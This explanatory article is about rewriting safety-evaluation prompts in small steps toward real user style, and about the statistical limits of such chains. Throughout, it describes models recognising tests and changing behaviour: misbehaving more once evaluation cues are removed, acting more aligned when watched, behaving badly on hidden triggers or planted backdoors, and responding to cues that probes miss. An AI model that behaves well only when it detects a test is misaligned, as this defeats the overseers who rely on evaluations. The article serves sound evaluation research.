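# Rewriting safety test prompts step by step toward the style of real user traffic

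## Why test prompts differ from real messages, and what stepwise rewriting is

Stepwise rewriting is a way to check how much the wording of a safety test affects its result. A tester takes the prompts (the texts sent to a language model) from an existing test, rewrites them in small stages until they look like messages from real users, and measures the model's behaviour at each stage. Test prompts tend to be more complete and more carefully spelled and laid out than real messages, so a model that behaves well on a test prompt may behave differently when the same request is written like a real message.

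### Evaluation and deployment

A safety evaluation tests whether a model does something harmful, or helps with something it should refuse, under conditions the tester controls. Many evaluations consist of a few hundred written requests and a rule for scoring the answers. Others give the model a simulated job. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for signs that the models would sabotage safety research. Deployment is the use of the model outside the test, by real people or firms for their own purposes.

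Developers want to know about harm in deployment before it happens, so they have to rely on tests. According to the LessWrong post *A framework for eval awareness*, one defining feature of a good evaluation is that the model behaves the same way in testing and in deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats an evaluation as an inference from test performance to conditions that the test did not include. That inference needs enough prompts to detect the harm, test inputs that represent deployment inputs, and good behaviour that extends beyond the specific test items.

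The style of test prompts mostly affects whether they are representative of real messages. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answer to 520 independent prompts from the test distribution, Q, the tester can put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on its rate of harm on Q. This result places no limit on the model's rate of harm on the distribution of real messages, P, unless the tester has reason to think that P and Q are alike in the respects that matter. In principle, the model could fail only on a kind of message that is common in P and almost absent from Q.

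P and Q look different. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of users' chats with language models. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. A second measure, which compares whole sentences, gave almost the same result. Some of the gap, probably a lot of it, must come from content rather than style, because the benchmarks ask for harmful things and most people chatting with an assistant do not. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and that messages from real attackers could be much more similar to the benchmarks.

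### Sensitivity to wording, and recognition of the test

A model computes its answer from the exact text it receives, so rephrasing a request can change the answer even if the model doesn't suspect a test. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports an example from email assistants. Formal phrasing lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 13.9 points on one benchmark of acting through software tools and by 12.2 points on another, while casual phrasing made no significant difference on either. Neither phrasing had a significant effect on a third benchmark, which only asks for answers found in emails. These tests measure competence, not safety, but a tester who wrote formally would have underrated this model for casual users. Wording can also lead a tester to overrate a model. The method in *The Wording Effect* (2026) looks for changes in both directions, since a rewording that keeps the correct answer the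 same can turn a model's right answer wrong or its wrong answer right.

The other possibility is that the model recognises the test and acts on that recognition. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Some descriptions also include acting on that recognition. An OpenAI post on models that reason about oversight describes "alignment evaluation awareness" as acting more aligned because the model knows it is being tested, and Souly and colleagues also combine recognising with acting. It is better to separate the two, because a model could recognise every test and still behave as it would have anyway, in which case recognition would not make the prediction less accurate.

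A prompt's style can reveal that it is a test. The Alignment Forum post *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* states that a model can become nearly certain it is being tested when it sees something that almost never appears in real use, so that P(observation | deployment) ≈ 0. A message with a labelled scenario, a labelled question and four lettered options comes close, although students do paste exam questions into chatbots.

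There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described an experiment in which Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, edited the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Covert misbehaviour increased when the experimenters deleted passages about being evaluated, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was partial, and Hobbhahn offered several possible explanations. He also reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint of one experimental training run to 20.6% at a late one. According to a second-hand account in the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo later could not fully complete an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness made the results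 too hard to interpret.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model is sensitive to wording, the tester needs prompts phrased the way users phrase them, in roughly the right proportions. If the model recognizes the test, the error is more likely to make it look better than it is, and rewording helps only to the extent that the wording gave the test away. A change of style cannot remove suspicion caused by what the prompt asks for. Souly and colleagues separate recognition that comes from the task from recognition that comes from the environment, meaning the simulated user's messages and the results that tools return. They built a careful imitation of a coding assistant and asked models to pick out the simulated transcript from a pair in which the other was real. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On tasks that offered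 a chance of sabotage, the models still judged the simulated transcripts more test-like than the real ones.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe (a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations) that almost perfectly separated benchmark questions from chat messages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Devbunova then had another model rewrite real chat messages as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. When the rewriting changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, the figure was about 0%. In this model, then, the probe was mostly detecting layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it covers, but Devbunova's result raises the question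 of how much of that separation also comes from layout.

### The chain of rewrites

"Style" covers register, layout, length and typing errors, which can vary separately. Register is the level of formality and the habits of wording that fit a situation. A solicitor's letter and a text to a flatmate can ask for the same thing in different registers. Length alone can be a strong cue. Before Devbunova matched the two sets for length, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message had 113.

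The target traffic is the set of real user messages whose style the rewrites move toward. This set has to be specific, because people write differently to a coding tool than to a general chatbot. A chain of rewrites is a series of versions of the same test prompts, numbered 0 to k, each slightly closer in style to the target traffic than the one before. Version 0 contains the source prompts, which are the test prompts as their authors first wrote them. A step is the change from one version to the next.

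Here is a harmless prompt in three versions, constructed for illustration and not taken from any benchmark or any user. Version 0 is a formal test item:

> Question: An individual has stored cooked rice in a sealed container in a refrigerator at 4 °C for three days. State whether the rice is safe to eat and provide one reason for your answer.

Version 1 is a plain request:

> I cooked some rice three days ago and it's been in a sealed container in the fridge at 4 °C since then. Is it safe to eat? Please give me one reason.

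Version 2 is a hurried message with typos:

> hey got cooked rice thats been in the frige 3 days, seald tub, 4c. safe to eat?? one reason pls

All three versions contain the same facts and ask for a verdict and one reason. But the step from version 0 to version 1 drops the label, moves from the third person to the first, and turns an instruction into a question. A careful tester would split it into several steps. Keeping the fridge temperature also makes version 2 slightly odd, since few people in a hurry would mention it, but deleting it removes information relevant to the answer.

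### One jump or many steps

It takes less work to rewrite a test prompt into user style in a single step and compare the two versions. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did this with 371 role-play prompts in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven rewrites in the style of real use, as alternatives rather than successive steps. A probe scored each rewrite for realism, meaning how much it resembled real use, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the original. Six models then answered both the original and the final version, and the share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average.

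A tester can use a single jump to find out whether behaviour differs between two styles, but it is much less useful for finding out why. In one example from Xiong and colleagues, the original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to spread rumours about a co-worker named Emily, then gives a colleague's remark after the label "question:" and leaves a space after "answer:". In the rewrite, a person competing with Emily for a promotion asks what to say to make her work look worse. The rewrite drops the labels and loosens the prose, but it also changes the model's role from playing a character to advising someone who apparently means to do this. That last change isn't one of style, and if the model refuses the rewrite, any of the changes could be the cause.

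With a chain, the tester would remove the labels in one version, loosen the register in another, and measure the model after each. The move from role play to advice would then show up as a step that alters the task, and the tester could discard it. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₖ be the model's refusal rates on the successive versions. The chain gives every difference sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁, while the jump gives only their sum, sₖ − s₀. The individual differences matter most when they cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the prompts at version 0, 66% at version 2 and 80% again at version 4. Comparing only the first and last versions would show no effect of style.

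The extra information takes more money and labour, since k steps require k + 1 runs of the test instead of two, and someone has to check every intermediate version. A single jump is probably enough to find out only whether style matters for a given model and test. A chain is worthwhile when the tester wants to know where along it the behaviour changes. Whether a series of small, harmless-looking steps also justifies a conclusion about real use is a separate, harder question.

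### What researchers have tried

Separate studies have used the parts of this method. Xiong and colleagues used a realism score to select rewrites. Souly and colleagues compared simulated transcripts with logs of real use, but they improved the whole simulated environment rather than rewording prompts in stages. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, screened rewritten prompts against real user messages. A judge model compared each rewrite with three real messages and picked which of the four was least likely to come from a human. The rewrite passed unless the judge picked it. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a judge choosing at random would pass three rewrites in four.

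The closest example of a rewriting chain comes from drug discovery. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, wrote 20 questions for a chemistry assistant at AstraZeneca and had a language model produce four variants of each, graded from very formal to very informal. A judge model then scored the answers to 70 of the 100 questions. At first, the most formal variants scored worst on every measure. But nine runs had failed for reasons unrelated to wording, and four of those failures came from one question that hit a technical limit at four levels of formality. After the researchers excluded the nine runs, three of the four quality measures were at their maximum at every level, and the fourth varied between 0.67 and 0.77 with no trend. With only 9 to 15 questions left per level, the researchers could easily have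 missed a modest effect.

Of these studies, only that one has both graded versions and a score for each level. However, it measured answer quality rather than safety, and its original questions were in the neutral middle of the scale. It also had no target traffic, because no representative collection of real queries to the assistant existed yet. As of October 2026, no known published study rewrites a set of safety prompts through several ordered versions toward a specified body of real messages and measures both the model's behaviour and its recognition of the test at every version. The full procedure is so far a design that combines parts researchers have tried separately.

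## What a chain of small steps can and cannot prove

Cryptographers often use a hybrid argument to show that two things are impossible to tell apart in practice, joining them through a series of small changes. Applied to a chain of rewrites, the conclusion would be that if no step changes the model's behaviour much, the model should treat the source prompts and the last version alike. The arithmetic of the argument carries over to safety tests, but the premises that make it a proof mostly don't.

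### The hybrid argument in cryptography

The technique goes back to Goldwasser and Micali. Their *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982) proposed an encryption scheme that reveals nothing about a message to an adversary who knows the method and sees the encrypted text. To prove such a claim, a cryptographer compares two sources of data, such as encryptions of two different messages, and shows that no efficient program can tell which source a sample came from. A distinguisher is a program that tries to tell the sources apart by reading a sample and outputting 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on samples from one source and on samples from the other.

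Kang (2014), in *Hybrid Arguments*, a set of notes from Tal Malkin's cryptography course at Columbia University, gives the argument in four steps:

1. Define a series of sources H₀, H₁, …, H_q that starts at one of the two original sources and ends at the other. The number of steps may grow only as a polynomial in the security parameter, a number such as the key length that sets how hard the scheme is to break.
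2. Apply the triangle inequality. A distinguisher's advantage between H₀ and H_q is no larger than the sum of its advantages between neighbours.
3. Prove, for each pair of neighbours, that every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the security parameter grows.
4. Add up the steps. A polynomial number of negligible advantages is still negligible, so no efficient distinguisher can separate the ends.

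Kang's worked example has only two steps. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random string, the seed s, into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. The example shows that the output still looks random when G runs twice, as G(G(s)). This doesn't follow directly from the definition of G, which covers only a single application to a random seed. Kang therefore adds an intermediate string, G(r), where r is truly random. If an efficient program could tell G(G(s)) from G(r), anyone could use it to tell G(s) from r by first applying G to the unknown string, which would contradict the definition. That G(r) looks random follows immediately from the definition. Adding G(r) lets each comparison rest on what is already assumed about G.

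The argument also works in reverse. If some distinguisher separates the ends of a k-step chain with advantage ε, its advantages on the single steps must add up to at least ε, so at least one step has an advantage of at least ε/k. *On Beating the Hybrid Argument* (Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues, 2013) describes this division by k as a loss, which is negligible when k is much smaller than 1/ε and a major stumbling block when k is comparable or larger. By that standard, the loss is usually serious for a tester. If the refusal rate differs by 20 points between the ends, 1/ε is only 5. Over ten steps the average change may be as small as 2 points, which a test of a few hundred prompts would probably miss.

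### When the steps are measurements

Let D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ be the versions of a prompt set, and let pᵢ be the rate at which a model shows some behaviour on Dᵢ. The behaviour could be refusing, lying, or mentioning that this looks like a test. Then

|p₀ − pₖ| ≤ |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₂| + … + |pₖ₋₁ − pₖ|.

This is true of any list of numbers, so it needs no assumption about the model or the rewriting. How useful it is depends on the size of the terms on the right. In cryptography they can be so small that a million steps with an advantage of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each add up to about 2⁻⁸⁰, which is still negligible. Changes in a safety test are measured in percentage points, and ten steps of 0.1 can add up to 1. A model could therefore show a behaviour on none of the source prompts and on all of the prompts in version 10, even if no single step moved the rate by more than ten points.

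Kang's third step also requires the result to hold for every efficient distinguisher. Cryptographers prove this by reduction, as in the example above, where any program that separated the neighbours would break G. We have no comparable assumption about language models that would let us prove a lower-case message and a capitalised one have the same effect. A tester covers only the distinguishers that someone ran, which might be a refusal count, a probe and a judge model. If the refusal rate stays at 70% across a step, the answers to the other 30% of prompts could still have become more detailed and more dangerous.

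A measured change of zero also comes with a margin of error, whereas the cryptographer's bound is a theorem, given the assumptions. And H_q is exactly the source that the cryptographer wants to reason about, while version k only resembles the target traffic. Even a perfect chain would therefore not cover the gap between version k and that traffic.

### Comparing the two ends directly

A cryptographer builds the chain because no single assumption connects its two ends. A tester can compare the ends directly by running the model on version 0 and version k.

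Comparing the first and last versions directly limits the overall difference more tightly than the chain does. Suppose each of ten steps shows no change, with a margin of error of 4 points either way. The total difference could then be as large as 40 points, by the triangle inequality. A direct comparison of versions 0 and 10 that also showed no change, with the same number of prompts and the same margin, would limit it to 4. Adding the changes with their signs doesn't make the intermediate runs useful for this estimate, because their rates cancel. A tester who wants only the overall difference should therefore spend the whole budget on the first and last versions.

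A chain is therefore useful mainly for locating the change that matters, and even then it only suggests where to look. If the refusal rates on five successive versions are 80%, 79%, 80%, 62% and 61%, the edit between versions 2 and 3 is the most likely cause of the drop, but edits can interact. For example, typos might lower the refusal rate only once the labels are gone. A chain that added the typos first would then show the drop when the labels were removed. Applying the suspected edit alone to version 0 is a quick way to check whether it lowers the refusal rate by itself.

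Intermediate versions also help a reviewer spot an edit that alters the task. But small changes in meaning add up, as small changes in behaviour do. Ten edits that each almost preserve a request can together turn it into a different one, so the reviewer also has to compare every version with version 0.

Finally, a chain shows a trend. If the rate changes over the early steps but stays flat over the last three, the tester has some reason to expect little further change on real messages. If the rate is still falling at version k, the tester has good reason to distrust version k as a prediction. Neither inference is a proof, because no inequality rules out a jump between the last version and the target traffic.

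### Total variation distance

Measuring one behaviour does not show what the model does on the others. A bound on the difference between the prompt distributions would cover every behaviour at once. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the standard measure of this difference, total variation distance. For distributions P and Q, it is the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A, where an event can be any yes-or-no property of a prompt. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

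Suppose 70% of prompts in one population carry a label such as "Question:", 20% are plain requests and 10% are full of typos, and the shares in another population are 10%, 40% and 50%. Carrying a label is the property whose share differs most, by 60 points. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the same, (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. This is the distance between the two mixes of categories. The distance between the full texts is at least as large, because prompts in the same category can also differ.

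The bound on behaviour follows from an equivalent definition of TV, which Srivastava also gives. Suppose we draw one prompt from P and one from Q, coordinating the draws so that they produce the same text as often as possible. The texts then differ with probability exactly TV(P, Q). A fixed model has the same chance of any given behaviour whenever it receives the same text, so only draws with different texts can contribute to a difference in rates. Hence |p_P − p_Q| ≤ TV(P, Q) for any behaviour, including refusals, deception and behaviours nobody has thought to measure. "Fixed" means the same weights, settings and surrounding instructions, with no memory of earlier prompts.

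The bound is useless if applied literally to a chain of rewrites. If every prompt in version 1 differs from every prompt in version 0 by even a comma, the two lists share no prompts and their distance is 1. The distance is informative only for the wider populations that the lists represent, such as all the requests a formal writer might have produced. Nobody can compute that distance, because nobody knows the probability of every possible message, so it has to be estimated, usually with a classifier.

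### What a classifier can show

Srivastava derives that when a prompt is equally likely to come from either population, the best possible classifier misidentifies its source with probability (1 − TV)/2. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two populations, is therefore 1/2 + TV/2. If a trained classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 80% on new prompts, TV must be at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, apart from sampling error.

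A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance between two sets of prompts, because a better classifier might exist. A tester who wants to limit the change in behaviour needs an upper bound. Even a classifier that scores 50%, no better than guessing, may have missed a real difference. A pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. If it turns n random bits into 2n bits, it can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so the distance between its output and truly random strings is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is practically 1. Yet no efficient classifier can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

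Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, reports something similar on a small scale in a language model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tended to agree with a false claim when the prompt presented the user as a flat-earther rather than a scientist. Santos-Grueiro then trained the model under increasing pressure to stop encoding this difference in its last layer. A probe on that layer fell to roughly chance accuracy at a pressure of about 0.5, but the model went on agreeing with the false claim until the pressure reached about 1.0. Between those points, the model's behaviour still depended on a cue that the probe could no longer detect. The evidence is thin, since each behavioural reading used one fixed prompt, and a freshly trained probe might have done better. That second possibility is also why a classifier's failure doesn't prove that a cue is gone, since another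 classifier might still detect it.

High probe accuracy is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changes. Devbunova's probe separated benchmark questions from chat messages almost perfectly, so the distance between those two populations is near 1. The resulting bound on any difference in behaviour is also near 1, which means the model could treat the two populations identically or very differently.

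### Rare behaviours and long conversations

Even if the distance between test prompts and real messages were known to be small, the test could miss behaviour that occurs in real use. If the total variation distance were 0.05, the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time, yet a behaviour that never occurs on the test distribution could still occur in 5% of real messages. The ceiling of 0.57% that Kaur calculated for 520 harmless answers would rise to 5.57%. For a harm that matters at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the distance would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000, and no realistic experiment could establish that the best possible classifier scores no higher than the corresponding 50.005%.

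Rates this low still matter because deployed models answer so many messages. An increase of 0.1 percentage points is far too small for most safety tests to detect, but it means 1,000 extra cases in every million messages.

Small differences between prompts also add up over many messages as evidence of where the messages come from. Srivastava proves that if the distance for one message is τ, the distance for m independent messages is at most 1 − (1 − τ)ᵐ. With τ = 0.05, that ceiling is 0.64 for 20 messages and 0.99 for 100. The true distance may be lower, but a classifier applied to single messages can't show that it is. Even this ceiling may not hold within a conversation, because the messages come from one user and aren't independent. Santos-Grueiro points out that enough weak cues together may let a model switch its behaviour reliably.

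The same reasoning applies to a tester who compares answers. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) consider two systems that receive the same inputs and define the output shift as the average total variation distance between their answers. A test on N samples has an advantage of at most N times this shift. This bound also holds for one model that receives two versions of each request. If the shift is 0.001, no scoring method can gain an advantage above 0.1 from 100 answers. If the shift is zero on the requests in the test, no number of answers will reveal a difference that exists only on other requests. Su and colleagues also show that some test can detect any shift above zero, with a number of samples that grows as 1 divided by the square of the shift.

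### Mixing prompts and rewriting them

Gradually replacing the source prompts with finished user-style rewrites produces a chain in which every step is small in total variation distance. The rewrites could make up 10% of version 1, 20% of version 2, and so on up to 100%. With k equal steps, neighbouring mixtures are at most 1/k apart. Cryptographers do this when they extend a result from one sample to many, replacing the samples in a sequence one at a time.

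In a safety test, gradually changing the proportion of source prompts to rewrites has almost none of the benefit of gradually changing the prompts themselves. The expected refusal rate on a mixture is the weighted average of the rates on the two sets. If the model refuses 80% of the source prompts and 60% of the rewrites, it will refuse about 70% of a half-and-half mixture, which the tester could calculate without running it. Unless the model remembers earlier prompts, the results fall on a straight line whatever the model is doing. Each prompt still jumps straight from formal to messy, so mixing is no better than a single jump at finding the cause.

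Gradual rewriting, by contrast, changes each prompt only a little at each step, but the distance between neighbouring versions has no such limit and can be as high as 1, as with the comma above. The results can follow any pattern across the steps, including a sudden drop, so the intermediate runs are informative.

Cryptography also uses such chains. Tan and Vasudevan (2026), in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, study functions in which each output bit depends on a few randomly chosen bits of a secret input. Their chain starts with an output and the wiring diagram that produced it. Each step picks two input positions and, wherever the diagram uses either one, flips a coin to choose which of the two to use. After enough steps, the diagram is practically unrelated to the output. If a program can distinguish the two ends of a t-step chain with advantage ε, it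 can distinguish the versions before and after some single step with advantage on the order of ε/t.

Tan and Vasudevan use that small advantage to recover the secret. Swapping two positions makes no difference if the secret bits there are equal, and moves the instance toward randomness if they differ. The program's response to that step therefore shows whether the two bits match, which comparing only the ends of the chain would not. This takes a number of samples that grows roughly with (t/ε)². The number grows in much the same way for a tester who wants to locate an effect among many small steps.

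### Hidden triggers and information about the test

Srivastava's main results concern a model that behaves safely unless the input contains some trigger. Let u be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, v the larger share of deployment inputs that contain it, and L the difference in average harm between inputs with and without it. A tester draws m inputs from the test distribution, sees only the model's answers, and estimates the harm in deployment. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error of the estimate is at least (vL/4)(1 − u)ᵐ for at least one of two models, a safe one and one that the trigger makes unsafe.

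The last factor is the probability that the tester never meets the trigger, in which case the two models look identical. If u = 0.001, v = 0.3, L = 1 and m = 500, this probability is 61% and the expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points. The tester needs 2,996 inputs to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

This result makes a fairly good case for rewriting test prompts. If the trigger is something that rewriting adds, such as casual spelling, u rises as the prompts are rewritten. At u = 0.1, the chance of missing the trigger in 500 prompts is practically zero. But if it is something that the rewrites never add, such as a long history with the same user, u stays near zero in every version, and the chain shows no change at any step even though the model fails in deployment.

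Srivastava constructs triggers for which choosing each prompt in response to earlier answers doesn't help the tester, because every new prompt has the same small chance u of hitting one. But in that construction the triggers are on average just as rare in deployment, and the guaranteed error is at most uL/4, or 0.00025 in the example above. The result is a limit on finding rare failures and has little to do with differences between testing and deployment.

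A third result does separate the two completely. It relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves when one part of the input is the function's value for another part. Someone with the key can put a trigger into every deployment input, while a tester without the key who can't compute the function will practically never produce one. This describes a deliberately planted backdoor well. The result is weak evidence about failures that depend on style, because ordinary users' typos and slang contain no secret key.

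Santos-Grueiro instead bounds the difference in behaviour by how much the input reveals about whether the model is in a test. The measure is mutual information, I, which is 0 if the input reveals nothing. When tests and deployment are equally likely, it reaches at most 0.69 nats, or one bit, if the input settles the matter. For harm scored between 0 and B, the bound is

|average harm in testing − average harm in deployment| ≤ B√(2I).

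The derivation uses total variation distance as an intermediate step, so using that distance directly always gives a bound at least as tight under the same conditions. With B = 1, an input that fully reveals the test gives a bound of 1.18, which rules out no possible difference. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, I must be no more than 0.005 nats, under 1% of its maximum.

The bound also requires two conditions that its general statement omits. First, tests and deployment must be equally likely. If only 1% of interactions are tests and the model recognises all of them, I is about 0.056 nats and the formula gives a maximum difference of 0.33. But the model could behave safely in every test and harmfully everywhere else, which is a difference of 1. Second, the same action must count as equally harmful in both settings. A model that always deletes the files it finds might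 do no damage in a sandbox and a great deal on a customer's computer, even if its inputs don't reveal which setting it is in.

Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the inequality as a safety guarantee, and notes that I is generally intractable for long interactions. Researchers can use probes as a substitute, but if a probe finds no information about the test, some may still be present, just as when any other classifier fails.

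## How to build the intermediate prompts without changing what they test

A chain of rewrites isolates the effect of wording only if every version tests the same thing as version 0. If a rewrite also drops a fact or makes the user's purpose look more innocent, that could be why the model's behaviour changes. Before rewriting, the tester needs to decide which features may change, how much each should change, and how to catch a rewrite that changes anything else.

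### What has to stay fixed

Five things should stay as they were in version 0:

- the request: what the user wants the model to do, including each required part of the answer
- the facts: every detail that bears on a correct or safe answer, such as quantities, conditions and limits
- the risk: the harm a helpful answer could cause, and whatever the prompt reveals about the user's purpose
- the difficulty: how much the model has to work out or guess
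- the scoring rule: the standard by which the tester judges answers

A scoring program that looks for a letter after "Answer:" can't score a reply to a chatty message. The tester needs a scoring rule that works for every version, and should apply it to version 0 as well.

Difficulty is probably the easiest of the five to change by accident, because real messages leave a lot out. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two coding benchmarks. They found that 88% of the real requests, but only 7% of the benchmark problems, stated the problem and added at most minor extras, such as a link or a date. They then rewrote benchmark problems in the style of the real requests. Changing only the style moved the success rates of four models by an average of 0.0 points on bug fixes and −1.8 points on feature requests,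 and none of the eight individual changes was statistically significant. Removing the description of the desired behaviour from the bug reports lowered success by 8 points.

These results concern coding competence, and safety behaviour could be more sensitive to style. But they show that using fewer words and giving fewer facts are different interventions. A tester who cuts a prompt to the length of a real message may mostly be measuring the effect of missing information, which is worth measuring in a separate chain. If the style chain keeps all the facts, its last version will usually be more informative than real messages. This difference is part of the final gap between that version and real deployment.

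### Measuring the target traffic

The tester should compare test prompts only with similar requests that users wrote themselves. Kim and colleagues kept only the first request of each coding session, because the benchmarks also give the model a single request. More than half of those 1,589 first requests were not entirely the users' own writing. Language models had written 542 of them, mostly as plans that a coding tool submitted in the user's place, and software had wrapped its own text around another 273. If the model-written requests had been kept, the "user style" would partly have been the style of another model.

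The logs also need to be recent. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 annotated ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with a politeness marker such as "please" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Among requests to perform a task, the share that named the task explicitly fell from 62.9% to 48.0%, as more people pasted in a text or typed a fragment and left the model to infer what to do with it. More than half the prompts in each year continued an earlier conversation. Among opening messages, 55.4% still named the task in 2025, which is the better figure for a test of single messages. All the prompts came from conversations users had chosen to share, and the changes may reflect new users rather than new habits. A preliminary sample from a forum for ChatGPT enthusiasts showed the opposite trend.

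Transcripts of people talking to human staff are a poor substitute for chatbot logs. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) found that customers' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to chatbots, and 5.3% higher for grammar. The messages did not differ significantly in how informative or clear they were.

Rewritten prompts can match the average length or most common style of real traffic and still lack its variety, so it is better if the mix of styles in the last version of a chain resembles the mix in the target traffic. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries from a Danish-language search system with queries written by language models. The real queries had a median length of 5.5 words, and one model's keyword-style queries had a median of 6, but 8.8% of the real queries were single words, compared with only 0.2% of those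 keyword-style queries. Kim and colleagues gave all their rewrites the majority style of the real requests, which made every rewrite imperative, although only 51.3% of the real requests were.

### Six features and their doses

The table lists prompt features that a tester can change more or less separately. A dose is how much one step changes a feature.

| Feature | How to measure it in the target traffic | Graded dose | What it may disturb |
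|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and labels | Count labels, headings, bullet points and line breaks | Remove one kind of marking at a time | The required answer format; the line between instructions and quoted material |
| Grammatical person | Share of messages in the first and third person | One switch, for as many prompts as the target requires | Who acts, and with what purpose |
| Formality | Rating from 1 to 5; share of messages with politeness markers | One point on the scale | Hedges and conditions that soften a request |
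| Length | Median and quartiles of the word count | A fixed share of the gap | Facts and difficulty |
| Typos and casing | Errors per 100 words; share of messages without capitals | A growing number of errors, up to the target rate | Numbers, names and the word "not" |
| Incidental context | Share of messages with details irrelevant to the answer | One detail at a time | Apparent purpose; difficulty |

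To grade formality, Zhang and Yu had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each message from 1 to 5 for grammar, politeness and formality, and range of vocabulary. They then had the same model rewrite the message with each rating one point lower or one point higher, and rated the results again. The downward rewrites lowered the average ratings by 13% to 19%, while the upward ones raised them by 48% to 68%. Some of this asymmetry may arise because a message already rated 1 can't go lower. But rewrites can also overshoot. In their printed example, a message rated 3 on all three scales dropped to 1 when the target was 2. A tester should therefore record how much the ratings changed in the finished rewrite, rather than the change requested.

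Simple programs can supplement a model's ratings. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) measures real and simulated users' messages by word count, a readability formula, vocabulary range and the number of errors a rule-based grammar checker finds. These measures give the same result every time, though a grammar checker may count slang and product names as mistakes.

Layout should have its own step because, in the small model Devbunova studied, a probe for test-like prompts responded to layout but hardly at all to formal tone. Labels can also carry meaning. In a prompt that asks for a summary of an email, removing the label "Email:" may make it unclear where the instructions end.

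Grammatical person is not always worth changing. Kim and colleagues found no consistent difference in perspective between real coding requests and benchmark problems. Where the target traffic does use "I" more often, switching to the first person can change the risk. For example, rewriting "how do burglars choose houses" as "how do I choose a house to burgle" turns ordinary curiosity into a stated intention to commit burglary. A prompt also can't be half in the first person, so it has no intermediate version. Switching a few more prompts at each step would only produce mixtures of the two forms, and the tester would learn nothing new from them.

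Counterintuitively, real requests may contain less incidental context than benchmark prompts. In Kim and colleagues' data, 47.8% of benchmark bug reports contained material outside the main categories of information, such as links and dates, compared with 26.9% of real requests. Adding chatter to those benchmark prompts would probably have made them less like real requests. Personal details can also introduce sympathy or a plausible excuse, and either may affect whether a model refuses.

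Typos are easy to add in controlled amounts. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) varied the probability of a spelling error from 0 to 0.4 in ten levels. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) instead puts errors in 1 to 16 of the words or word fragments that a model reads. In a chain, the highest error rate should match that of the target traffic. The kind of error also matters, because Schmidtová and colleagues found that random letter substitutions harmed translation more than misspellings modelled on human ones. To protect the essential content, they added errors to a template before inserting the languages and the sentence to translate. A safety tester can protect quantities and names in the same way.

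### Whether to shorten or lengthen

Published rewriters change prompt length in opposite directions. The one that Xiong and colleagues used shortened prompts from an average of about 96 tokens (words or word fragments) to 90, because earlier research had found test prompts to be slightly longer than real ones. The one in the LessWrong post *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* doubled the length of scenarios of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, then doubled it again. The extra documents and chatter were meant to make a staged conflict less conspicuous.

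Whether a prompt should get shorter or longer depends on where the model will be used, so the target length should come from measuring that traffic rather than from a general rule. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly shared conversations and found that user messages averaged 33 tokens on Perplexity, 142 on ChatGPT and 185 on Gemini. In *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up, messages typically had between 5 and 9 words, depending on the group of users. A 90-token prompt would have to be shortened to match the Perplexity average and lengthened to match the Gemini one.

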